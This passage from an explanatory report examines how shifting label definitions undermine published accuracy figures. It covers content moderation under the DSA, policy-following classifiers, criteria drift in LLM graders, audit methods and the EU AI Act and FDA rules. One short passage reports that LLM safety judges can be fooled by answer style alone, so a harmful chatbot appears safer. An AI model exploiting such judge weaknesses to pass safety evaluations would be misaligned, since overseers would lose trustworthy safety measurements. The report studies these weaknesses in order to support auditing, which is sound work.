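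The European Commission says the template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Accuracy is harder to compare because the template does not specify what counts as an error. Platforms must describe their method and justify their choice of indicator, but the figures two platforms enter in the same column can measure different things.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. If reviewers relabel a random sample of the removals, they will find an error rate of about 10%. Now suppose 20 of the 100 wronged users appeal and 16 of them win. If the platform counts only decisions reversed on appeal as errors, it will report an error rate of 1.6%. Making appeals harder would lower that figure further.

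The two methods also respond differently to a policy change within the reporting period. If a platform narrows its rules in March and reviewers decide later appeals under the new text, they will reverse some January removals that were correct under the old rules. A platform that counts reversals as errors will then report that its classifier got worse. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* page says that the company restores content it removed incorrectly "or when circumstances change", so a restoration doesn't always mean the removal was a mistake.

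Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows that appeals reveal little on their own. In late 2024, Meta's quarterly actions against nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that more posts were wrongly removed, but not how many, because some groups of users appeal far more readily than others. In 2019, an expert group commissioned by Facebook recommended publishing reversal rates, but not as the only public measure of accuracy. Davy, who wrote before Meta released its precision figures, calls the accuracy indicators published so far under the Digital Services Act essentially meaningless.

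The template is also flawed because it limits accuracy, precision and recall to "automatically removed content". Among removed posts alone, overall accuracy equals precision, and recall is always 100% because the sample excludes violating posts that the classifier missed.

The rules handle changed definitions better than most. Platforms must report substantive changes that alter how numbers "are calculated or defined", or that would have changed numbers they have already published. A policy edit that relabels many posts should qualify. But the platform decides what is substantive, and it does not have to restate its earlier figures. It also reports the change in a free-text field of at most 5,000 characters, in a different template from the accuracy numbers, so a researcher who downloads only the numbers will not see it.

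### Classifiers that read the policy when they run

Meta has tested language models it trained on its Community Standards and says they are beginning to outperform humans in some policy areas. It does not say whose labels it counted as correct in that comparison. A model trained this way may need further training when the standards change.

OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models it released in October 2025. A user supplies a written policy and the content to check, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI trained the models to apply policies in general, so the user's policy defines the target category. Anyone who can edit that policy can change the category in minutes, without new labels or retraining.

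This removes the lag in which a classifier goes on enforcing an old rule, but it also removes a record of the change. Retraining usually leaves a new model version and a date, whereas here the definition of the category changes while the version number stays the same. An accuracy figure for such a system therefore applies only to a specific combination of model and policy text, and it is no longer valid once either one changes.

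OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once. It counted an item as correct only if the model's verdict matched the reference label under every policy. The larger model scored about 46% and the smaller about 44%, slightly above the 43% scored by OpenAI's much bigger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. These scores are low partly because the test is strict. If each item came with five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time.

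The test measures whether a model can keep several fixed categories apart, but not how it responds when someone rewrites one clause. Measuring that would require reference labels under both wordings. The experiments with rival definitions of protest and assassination found that models respond unevenly to such rewrites. OpenAI also cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on a complex risk, so some institutions will have reason to keep trained classifiers even though they are slower to update.

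### When the grader's criteria move

Developers also use language models to grade the output of other models, for instance to estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. The definition of each grade then depends on both the written rubric and how the grading model applies it.

People often change the rubric while they are using it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using a tool that helps people write criteria and check a model's grades against their own. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed their minds about the criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". It often reflects learning, as when someone sees a kind of failure they had not thought of and adds a rule for it. This differs from prevalence-induced concept change, in which people shift a boundary because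 examples have become rare.

The revised rubric may well be better, but outputs graded before the revision were judged by the old one. If a developer grades 200 answers, adds a criterion halfway through and does not regrade the earlier answers, the resulting failure rate mixes two definitions and does not measure failure under either. The developer can avoid this by settling the rubric on one set of answers and then measuring the rate on a fresh set, unless the fresh set prompts another revision.

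A fixed rubric does not guarantee stable grades either. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) tested models that judge whether an answer is harmful. When only the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge labelled safe rose by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A new chatbot that writes in a different style could therefore appear safer than its predecessor even if its answers are equally harmful.

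Published safety rates can also depend on company policy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives the share of answers that a grading model did not find unsafe under the relevant OpenAI policy. If OpenAI permitted something it had previously banned, that share would rise for the same answers. A reader comparing the cards for two models would need to know which policy text and grading model produced each figure.

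## Audits that can detect a moved definition

An institution may not publish the definition behind an accuracy figure, or may not know that its staff have changed how they apply it. An auditor with access to the institution's records can still find out whether the definition has changed, using six tests that differ in cost and in what they miss. The sample sizes below come from the earlier example of 100,000 people, in which the classifier flags 2,370 and a wider definition adds 2,000 people to a category of 1,000.

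### Grading the same flags under both definitions

If the old and new definitions are both written down, the auditor can draw a random sample of flagged items and have graders judge each one under both. In a sample of 400 flags from the example, about 135 should meet both definitions, 101 only the new one and 164 neither. The estimated share of flags added by the new definition would then be about 25%, give or take 4 points. With a sample of 100 flags, the margin would be about 8 points.

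Grading the same items twice is more precise than comparing two separate samples. If the auditor graded 400 flags under the old definition and a different 400 under the new one, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points, because each sample would have its own sampling error.

An auditor can measure how much of a published rise in precision comes from the new wording by checking current flags against the old definition. If the institution reports a rise from 34% to 59%, and 34% of current flags meet the old definition, the whole rise comes from cases that count only under the new one.

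An auditor can estimate how often graders make mistakes when the new definition only widens the old one, because any item that meets the old definition must also meet the new one. If ten of the 400 items come back as "old only", those ten are errors, and some of the 101 apparent added cases are probably errors too. Graders may also repeat a verdict they remember, so the auditor should leave a gap between the two rounds or use different graders, and vary which definition comes first.

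The test fails if the old criteria are lost or the records lack the information those criteria require. It also fails if staff start applying the same written definition differently, as police forces in England and Wales did, because there is only one written definition to grade by.

### Hiding old items in current work

A frozen reference set can reveal a change in labelling practice. This is a stored sample of items with labels and written criteria from a known date. The auditor mixes some of the items, unmarked, into the labellers' normal queue and compares the new labels with the stored ones.

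The choice of items matters more than their number. In the example, only 2% of the population are added cases, so a random set of 100 people would contain about two, and the rest would get the same label under either definition. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for researchers who label text with language models, recommends 100 items for most uses, including cases close to the boundary. It also advises researchers to decide in advance how much drift they will accept.

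An audit set full of borderline items will exaggerate the effect of a changed definition on ordinary work. If a third of the items change label, the auditor can't conclude that a third of all labels have changed. To estimate the effect on a published accuracy figure, the auditor has to weight each kind of item by its share of the real workload.

Annotators who label the same items twice will change some labels even if their standard stays the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items a second time. One gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67. An auditor should therefore check the direction of the changes. Random inconsistency moves about as many items into a category as out of it, while a widened definition mostly moves them in.

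The exact McNemar test makes this comparison by ignoring items that kept their label and treating each change as a coin toss. If six items move into the category and none move out, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 3%. With 15 moving in and five moving out, it is about 4%. The study's second annotator moved two items into the category "annoying" and none out, a split that uneven would occur by chance half the time.

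A lopsided result shows that labellers now judge the same items differently, but not whether a manager, a new colleague or a run of unusual cases caused the change. The test is unreliable if labellers recognise the old items, for instance because a post mentions last year's news, and label them more carefully. It is worthless if somebody has "corrected" the stored labels to match current practice, so the auditor should keep a copy of the original labels outside the institution.

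Many teams never keep a frozen copy of their early labels. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical papers on prion disease, lists several changes in what its annotators marked. For example, they at first did not mark "brain" as an anatomical location and later did. But the team had merged the training labels into one final version without keeping a frozen copy of each annotator's work, so it could not formally compare the two annotators' labels.

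### Sending the same cases to many teams

Labels can also differ between offices that use the same manual. An auditor can measure this by sending every office the same written cases. Laboratories have long checked each other this way in round-robin tests. Krause, Brodhun and colleagues (2006), in *Reliability of case definitions for public health surveillance*, applied the method to disease definitions in Germany.

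Germany introduced national case definitions in 2001. In June 2002 the Robert Koch Institute, the federal agency for disease surveillance, asked all 425 local health departments to classify written cases. Its staff had created 68 of these, covering 17 diseases, from real cases known to the agency. Each consisted of extracts from laboratory reports, doctors' forms or patient interviews. Each western department received 16 cases and each eastern department 20, because eastern states require reports of more diseases. Every department received the same four salmonella cases, which let the researchers check that the groups were comparable.

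Of the 425 departments, 396 replied. With the answers from state and federal epidemiologists, the study had 7,870 classifications:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Named the right disease | 89.0% |
| Chose the right category of evidence for the case | 51.8% |
| Sensitivity: reportable cases that they would have reported | 90.0% |
| Precision: cases they would have reported that were reportable | 76.6% |

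Participants would have reported 5,042 cases when only 4,291 met the official definitions, so they in effect applied definitions that were 17.5% wider. They missed 431 reportable cases and included 1,182 that did not qualify. Many accepted a single raised antibody level where the definition required a rise between two samples. Others classed diarrhoea as salmonellosis although nobody had identified a germ.

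These rates do not describe everyday reporting. Krause and colleagues chose mostly borderline cases and included rare diseases such as polio, which Germany had not recorded since 1998. Only a little over half of the local departments found the cases realistic.

Three epidemiologists reassessed every case after seeing the responses, and changed the official answer for five of the 68. Reassessing every case is fairer than discrepant resolution, which reopens only the disagreements. But reviewers who have seen the responses may still shift the official answers towards the majority response. A panel that had not seen the responses would have avoided this problem.

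Participants in the study had about three times the odds of classifying symptoms correctly when the definition was a checklist rather than a paragraph, but the checklists and paragraphs covered different diseases, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the disease. The agency still rewrote its definitions as checklists, which was reasonable because participants had often been unable to tell whether a patient had to have every symptom listed or only some.

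A single round of labelling shows that offices differ, but not that any of them has changed its definition. To detect a change, the auditor has to repeat the round with the same cases, or compare offices that have received new guidance with offices that have not. The number of cases matters more than the number of labellers, because even a hundred labellers judging the same ten cases reveal little about how they would label other cases.

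The main weakness is that participants know they are being tested. They may open a manual that they rarely consult on a busy day, so the results can show how well they can apply the definition rather than how they usually apply it. Hidden items avoid this problem, but only if each office's queue can include them.

### Looking for breaks at known dates

An auditor who cannot ask anyone to label anything can start with counts the institution already has: how many items the classifier flagged each week, how many of those staff labelled positive, and what the positives had in common. The auditor lists the dates of policy revisions, staff changes and software updates first, and only then looks for jumps at those dates. Different causes leave different patterns. In the table, the lower threshold flags 90% of the original category, 45% of the added cases and 2% of everyone else:

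| What changed | Flags | Share of flags labelled positive | Share of those positives that meet the old definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,370 | 33.8% | 100% |
| Graders adopt the wider definition | 2,370 | 59.1% | 57% |
| The original category doubles in size | 3,160 | 50.6% | 100% |
| The institution lowers the threshold | 3,740 | 24.1% | 100% |
| Engineers retrain the classifier, and graders adopt the wider definition | 3,420 | 71.6% | 35% |

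If the share of positives jumps while the number of flags stays the same, that suggests the graders changed how they label cases. When both rise, either the population or the definition may have changed, and the auditor needs the last column to tell which. Counts alone do not supply that column, but the age, severity or score of the positives may indicate what changed. After the 2022 Lyme revision, for example, the extra cases were disproportionately among older people.

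An audit can detect a large rise with much less data than a small one. About 60 labelled flags on each side of the date give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 34% to 59%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 34% to 40%, an audit needs about 1,000 on each side.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, for example, the second annotator called 5.6% of the 2026 items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend inside either batch. The annotators labelled the batches on different days, and the team analysed the first before starting the second. The change of day or the earlier analysis could explain this break, among other possible causes, and the counts can't show which did.

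This test misses gradual changes and revisions that offices adopt in different years, as happened with the pregnancy checkbox on US death certificates. An auditor who tries enough dates will also find a break by chance. Testing 20 dates at the usual 5% significance level produces one false alarm on average.

### Comparing with an outcome somebody else records

Institutions can change their labels more easily than they can change deaths, bankruptcies or answers to a household survey. If a category has widened to include milder cases, average outcomes within it should improve, as death rates did among US patients whose billing codes listed sepsis.

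Suppose that 20% of the original category and 5% of the added cases later suffer some harm that a separate body records. Before the revision, 160 of the 800 flagged people whom staff labelled positive come to harm, or 20%. After it, 190 of 1,400 do, or 13.6%. The rate among all 2,370 flagged people is the same as before, so the auditor can conclude that the change was in the labels rather than the people. Detecting a fall of this size requires about 530 positives from each period.

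The comparison with all flagged people is necessary because outcomes can change even when the label's definition does not. If a hospital treats sepsis better, deaths fall among all the patients it flags, not only among those it labels positive. The institution's own actions can also prevent anyone from observing the outcome. Once a bank freezes an account, nobody will learn whether the next payment would have been fraudulent. The outside body may also revise its own definitions.

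Labels in some categories can't be checked against a later outcome. A court ruling or a survey can provide evidence about whether a crime took place, but no later event settles whether a post was hateful.

### Checking unflagged items

Institutions are likely to run most of these tests only on people the classifier flagged. The tests can therefore miss a review that rereads false alarms under a broader definition but leaves everyone else's label alone. The resulting precision is correct under the broader definition, so an auditor who regraded the flags would find nothing wrong. The auditor has to check people the classifier did not flag, which is expensive.

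In the example, the classifier leaves 97,630 people unflagged. They include 200 missed members of the original category, or 0.2%, and 1,400 missed added cases. A random check of 1,000 unflagged people should find about two of the first group and 14 of the second:

| | Original definition | Wider definition |
|---|---|---|
| Missed members expected in 1,000 checks | 2 | 16 |
| 95% range for sensitivity | 53% to 97% | 36% to 61% |
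| True sensitivity | 80% | 46.7% |

The ranges treat the number of correct flags as known. Under the wider definition, 1,000 checks are enough to refute a claimed sensitivity of 87.5%, the figure the one-sided review would produce. The same number of checks gives almost no information about sensitivity under the original definition, which leaves 200 people missed. To estimate that number to within 20%, the auditor would have to find about 65 of them by checking roughly 32,000 people, a third of everyone unflagged.

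An auditor can find missed cases with fewer checks by sampling more heavily from people who scored just below the threshold. If three quarters of the 200 missed cases were among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged people, 1,000 checks in that group would find about 30. The auditor still has to sample the other unflagged people, because a classifier trained on the old definition can give very low scores to cases that only the new definition includes. The results from the two groups then have to be weighted by group size.

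Records of unflagged people are often thin because nobody has investigated those people. Filling the gaps may be unacceptable. A hospital can reread charts it already holds, but a police force or a bank would have to look into the lives of people it has no reason to suspect.

### Why drift monitors can miss a changed rule

Most drift-monitoring software can miss a moved definition, though the many institutions that run it may assume otherwise, because it compares the data a classifier receives now with the data it received earlier. The population stability index, a common measure in finance, compares how many cases fall into each band of a score or input in the two periods, and users typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. If graders adopt a wider definition and nothing else changes, the inputs and scores stay the same and the index is zero.

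In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested this limit on a public set of about 590,000 card transactions by introducing several kinds of drift and withholding the fraud labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. When the inputs had changed, a combination of label-free indicators detected the drift in every period. When only the link between inputs and labels had changed, the indicators detected nothing. A better algorithm would not help, because the unlabeled data contain no trace of the change.

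Other tools estimate accuracy from the classifier's own confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 payments a 70% chance of being fraudulent, about 70 of them should be fraudulent. But the confidence reflects the definition used in the training labels. In the example, a perfectly calibrated tool would still estimate a precision of 34% and a sensitivity of 80% after the definition was widened, when the true figures were 59% and 47%.

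Monitors that use fresh labels can also miss a moved definition. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal tests for hospitals, one of which raises an alarm when performance falls by more than a set margin. That is sensible for protecting patients, but if the hospital monitors precision, widening the category raises the figure and the alarm does not go off. An auditor looking for a moved definition needs an alarm that responds to changes in both directions.

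Dolin and colleagues also point out that tests for a change in the patient population assume that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. Hospitals usually can't verify that assumption without new labels.

### Changes that look like a new definition

An audit can also mistake another change for a changed definition. For example, labellers can apply a different standard as they tire over a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A larger share of healthy women therefore received a positive reading later in the morning, much as if the radiologists had broadened their definition of a suspicious scan.

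Ordinary quality checks may not detect that an annotator's definition has moved. In a well-known set of labelled photographs, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. An auditor can distinguish fatigue from a new definition by spreading hidden items across the day, since fatigue should ease after a rest but a new definition will persist the next morning.

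Late labels create a false trend at the end of a series. In card fraud, a bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, days or weeks later. If customers have reported 60% of frauds after a month, a classifier with a true precision of 34% will have a measured precision of about 20% for the latest month, and that figure will rise as complaints arrive. An analyst might wrongly attribute the low figure to a narrower definition or a worse classifier. An audit can avoid this error by comparing every month at the same age, for example using only the labels known 120 days after each payment. Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly wait at least that long before evaluating a fraud model.

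Precision can also rise because the population has changed, for example when the original category doubles in size. The best way to distinguish this from a moved definition is to have labellers label hidden items from a frozen set, because the content of those items doesn't change with the population. If labellers still give them the stored labels, the auditor should look for the cause in the population or the classifier.

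### The records an audit needs

Every one of these tests is easier, and some are possible only, if the institution has kept certain records:

- the full text of each definition and the dates it was in force, with any guidance that labellers received
- the reason for each revision, who proposed it and who approved it
- for each label, the version of the definition, the date, the person or software responsible and the information available to them
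- for each published figure, the definition, classifier version, threshold and sample behind it

The record should include the guidance given to labellers, because it may differ from the official text. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) draws on interviews with people who build systems such as pedestrian detectors, and two of them described problems that an archive of official policies would miss. One said of labelling instructions that "by the time they reach annotators, the instructions are incomplete or altered". The other complained of guidelines 140 pages long.

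Some projects already keep most of the records such an audit needs. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for a collection of Chinese court decisions, requires that users be able to trace any label to the version of the guidelines behind it, and that major rule changes have a clear date and scope. The project also allows "supplementary clarifications" during the work if they leave existing data comparable. Because a clarification can change how borderline items are labeled, the safest course is to regrade a few dozen of them before and after each clarification.

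Lamaakal's repair method stores past definitions and the records that each revision affected. He included them to save computation when an old rule returns, but an auditor could also use them to list every label that a revision changed.

When an institution revises a definition, it should also restate its past figures by grading one sample under both the old and new definitions and publishing both results. The sample should come from before the change because staff may later stop recording what the old definition requires, as happened after the AIDS definition changed in 1993.

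Records are of limited use if the people whose performance is being measured also control the audit. An independent auditor should draw the sample, because an institution that chooses which items to regrade can pick ones that give the result it wants. The inspectors of English and Welsh police forces, for instance, started from the public's reports instead of the forces' own crime records. The graders should not know which items the classifier flagged or which verdict would improve the score. The auditor also needs the right to publish the result and a fee that doesn't depend on it.

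Expertise is a reason to use insiders as auditors, since the people who know a category best often work for the institution that defines it. The Robert Koch Institute wrote Germany's case definitions, and it also wrote the test cases and answer key for its study of them. The study was still highly critical of the definitions, so insiders can run an honest audit, though readers have to take more on trust when they do.

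### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its main accuracy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include certain systems for policing, hiring and credit scoring, and many medical devices. Its list of high-risk uses expressly excludes financial fraud detection and does not include ordinary content moderation.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. Its provider must also declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A metric is a formula such as precision, and the article does not say that the provider must also state the definition graders used to decide that a flag was correct. Other parts of the Act fill some of this gap. The provider has to state the system's intended purpose, and its technical file, which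 regulators but not the public can demand, must describe how staff labelled the data and what changed over the system's life.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime after sale to check that it still complies, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan* explains. The Act originally required the European Commission to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan, which could have included a field for the current label definition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, removing that power and instead requiring the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

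Under the EU AI Act, a provider needs a new assessment if it makes a "substantial modification", which is a change to the system that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A company that started selling its sepsis detector as a detector of all severe infections would probably need a new assessment. It probably would not need one if it only started measuring the detector's accuracy against a looser definition of sepsis, because the system would be the same even though the accuracy figure would mean something different.

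The amendment also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so an institution that redefines its category without changing the design would seem to keep the exemption.

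Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the amendment did not change that exclusion. A European army with a system like the one reported in Gaza would not have to declare the system's accuracy under the Act.

### FDA guidance and TRIPOD+AI

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new permission before making a major change to the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that uses AI, the manufacturer can seek approval of future changes in advance by submitting a plan for them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their effects. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes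 without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The changes have to stay within the intended use, and the plan should cover how the manufacturer establishes its reference labels. So a company that widened the condition its device claims to detect would generally have to tell the regulator. The guidance isn't binding, but the legal duty to seek permission is. For smaller changes that need no permission, the December 2024 version of the FDA guidance says manufacturers must document them in their own files, which patients and doctors don't normally see.

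All of this concerns modifications to the device. If a medical society rewrites the definition of a disease, or a hospital starts grading alerts by a different definition, the published accuracy becomes outdated even though the manufacturer has modified nothing and no one has broken a rule. Monitoring might reveal this, but according to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

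TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers published studies that develop or test models for predicting a patient's diagnosis or future health. Authors who follow it define the outcome, explain why they chose it, and say how and when they assessed it. They also report any difference in the outcome between the development and evaluation data. Their study would therefore reveal a gap between its training and grading definitions. The AI Act's accuracy declaration and the FDA's rules on modifications would not reliably show readers that gap.

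But the checklist is a reporting guideline with no legal force, and it applies to a study at the time of publication. It does not oblige a hospital to update the figure on its website if the definition changes two years later. The Digital Services Act comes closer to imposing such a duty, since it requires online platforms to report substantive changes in how they define their numbers.
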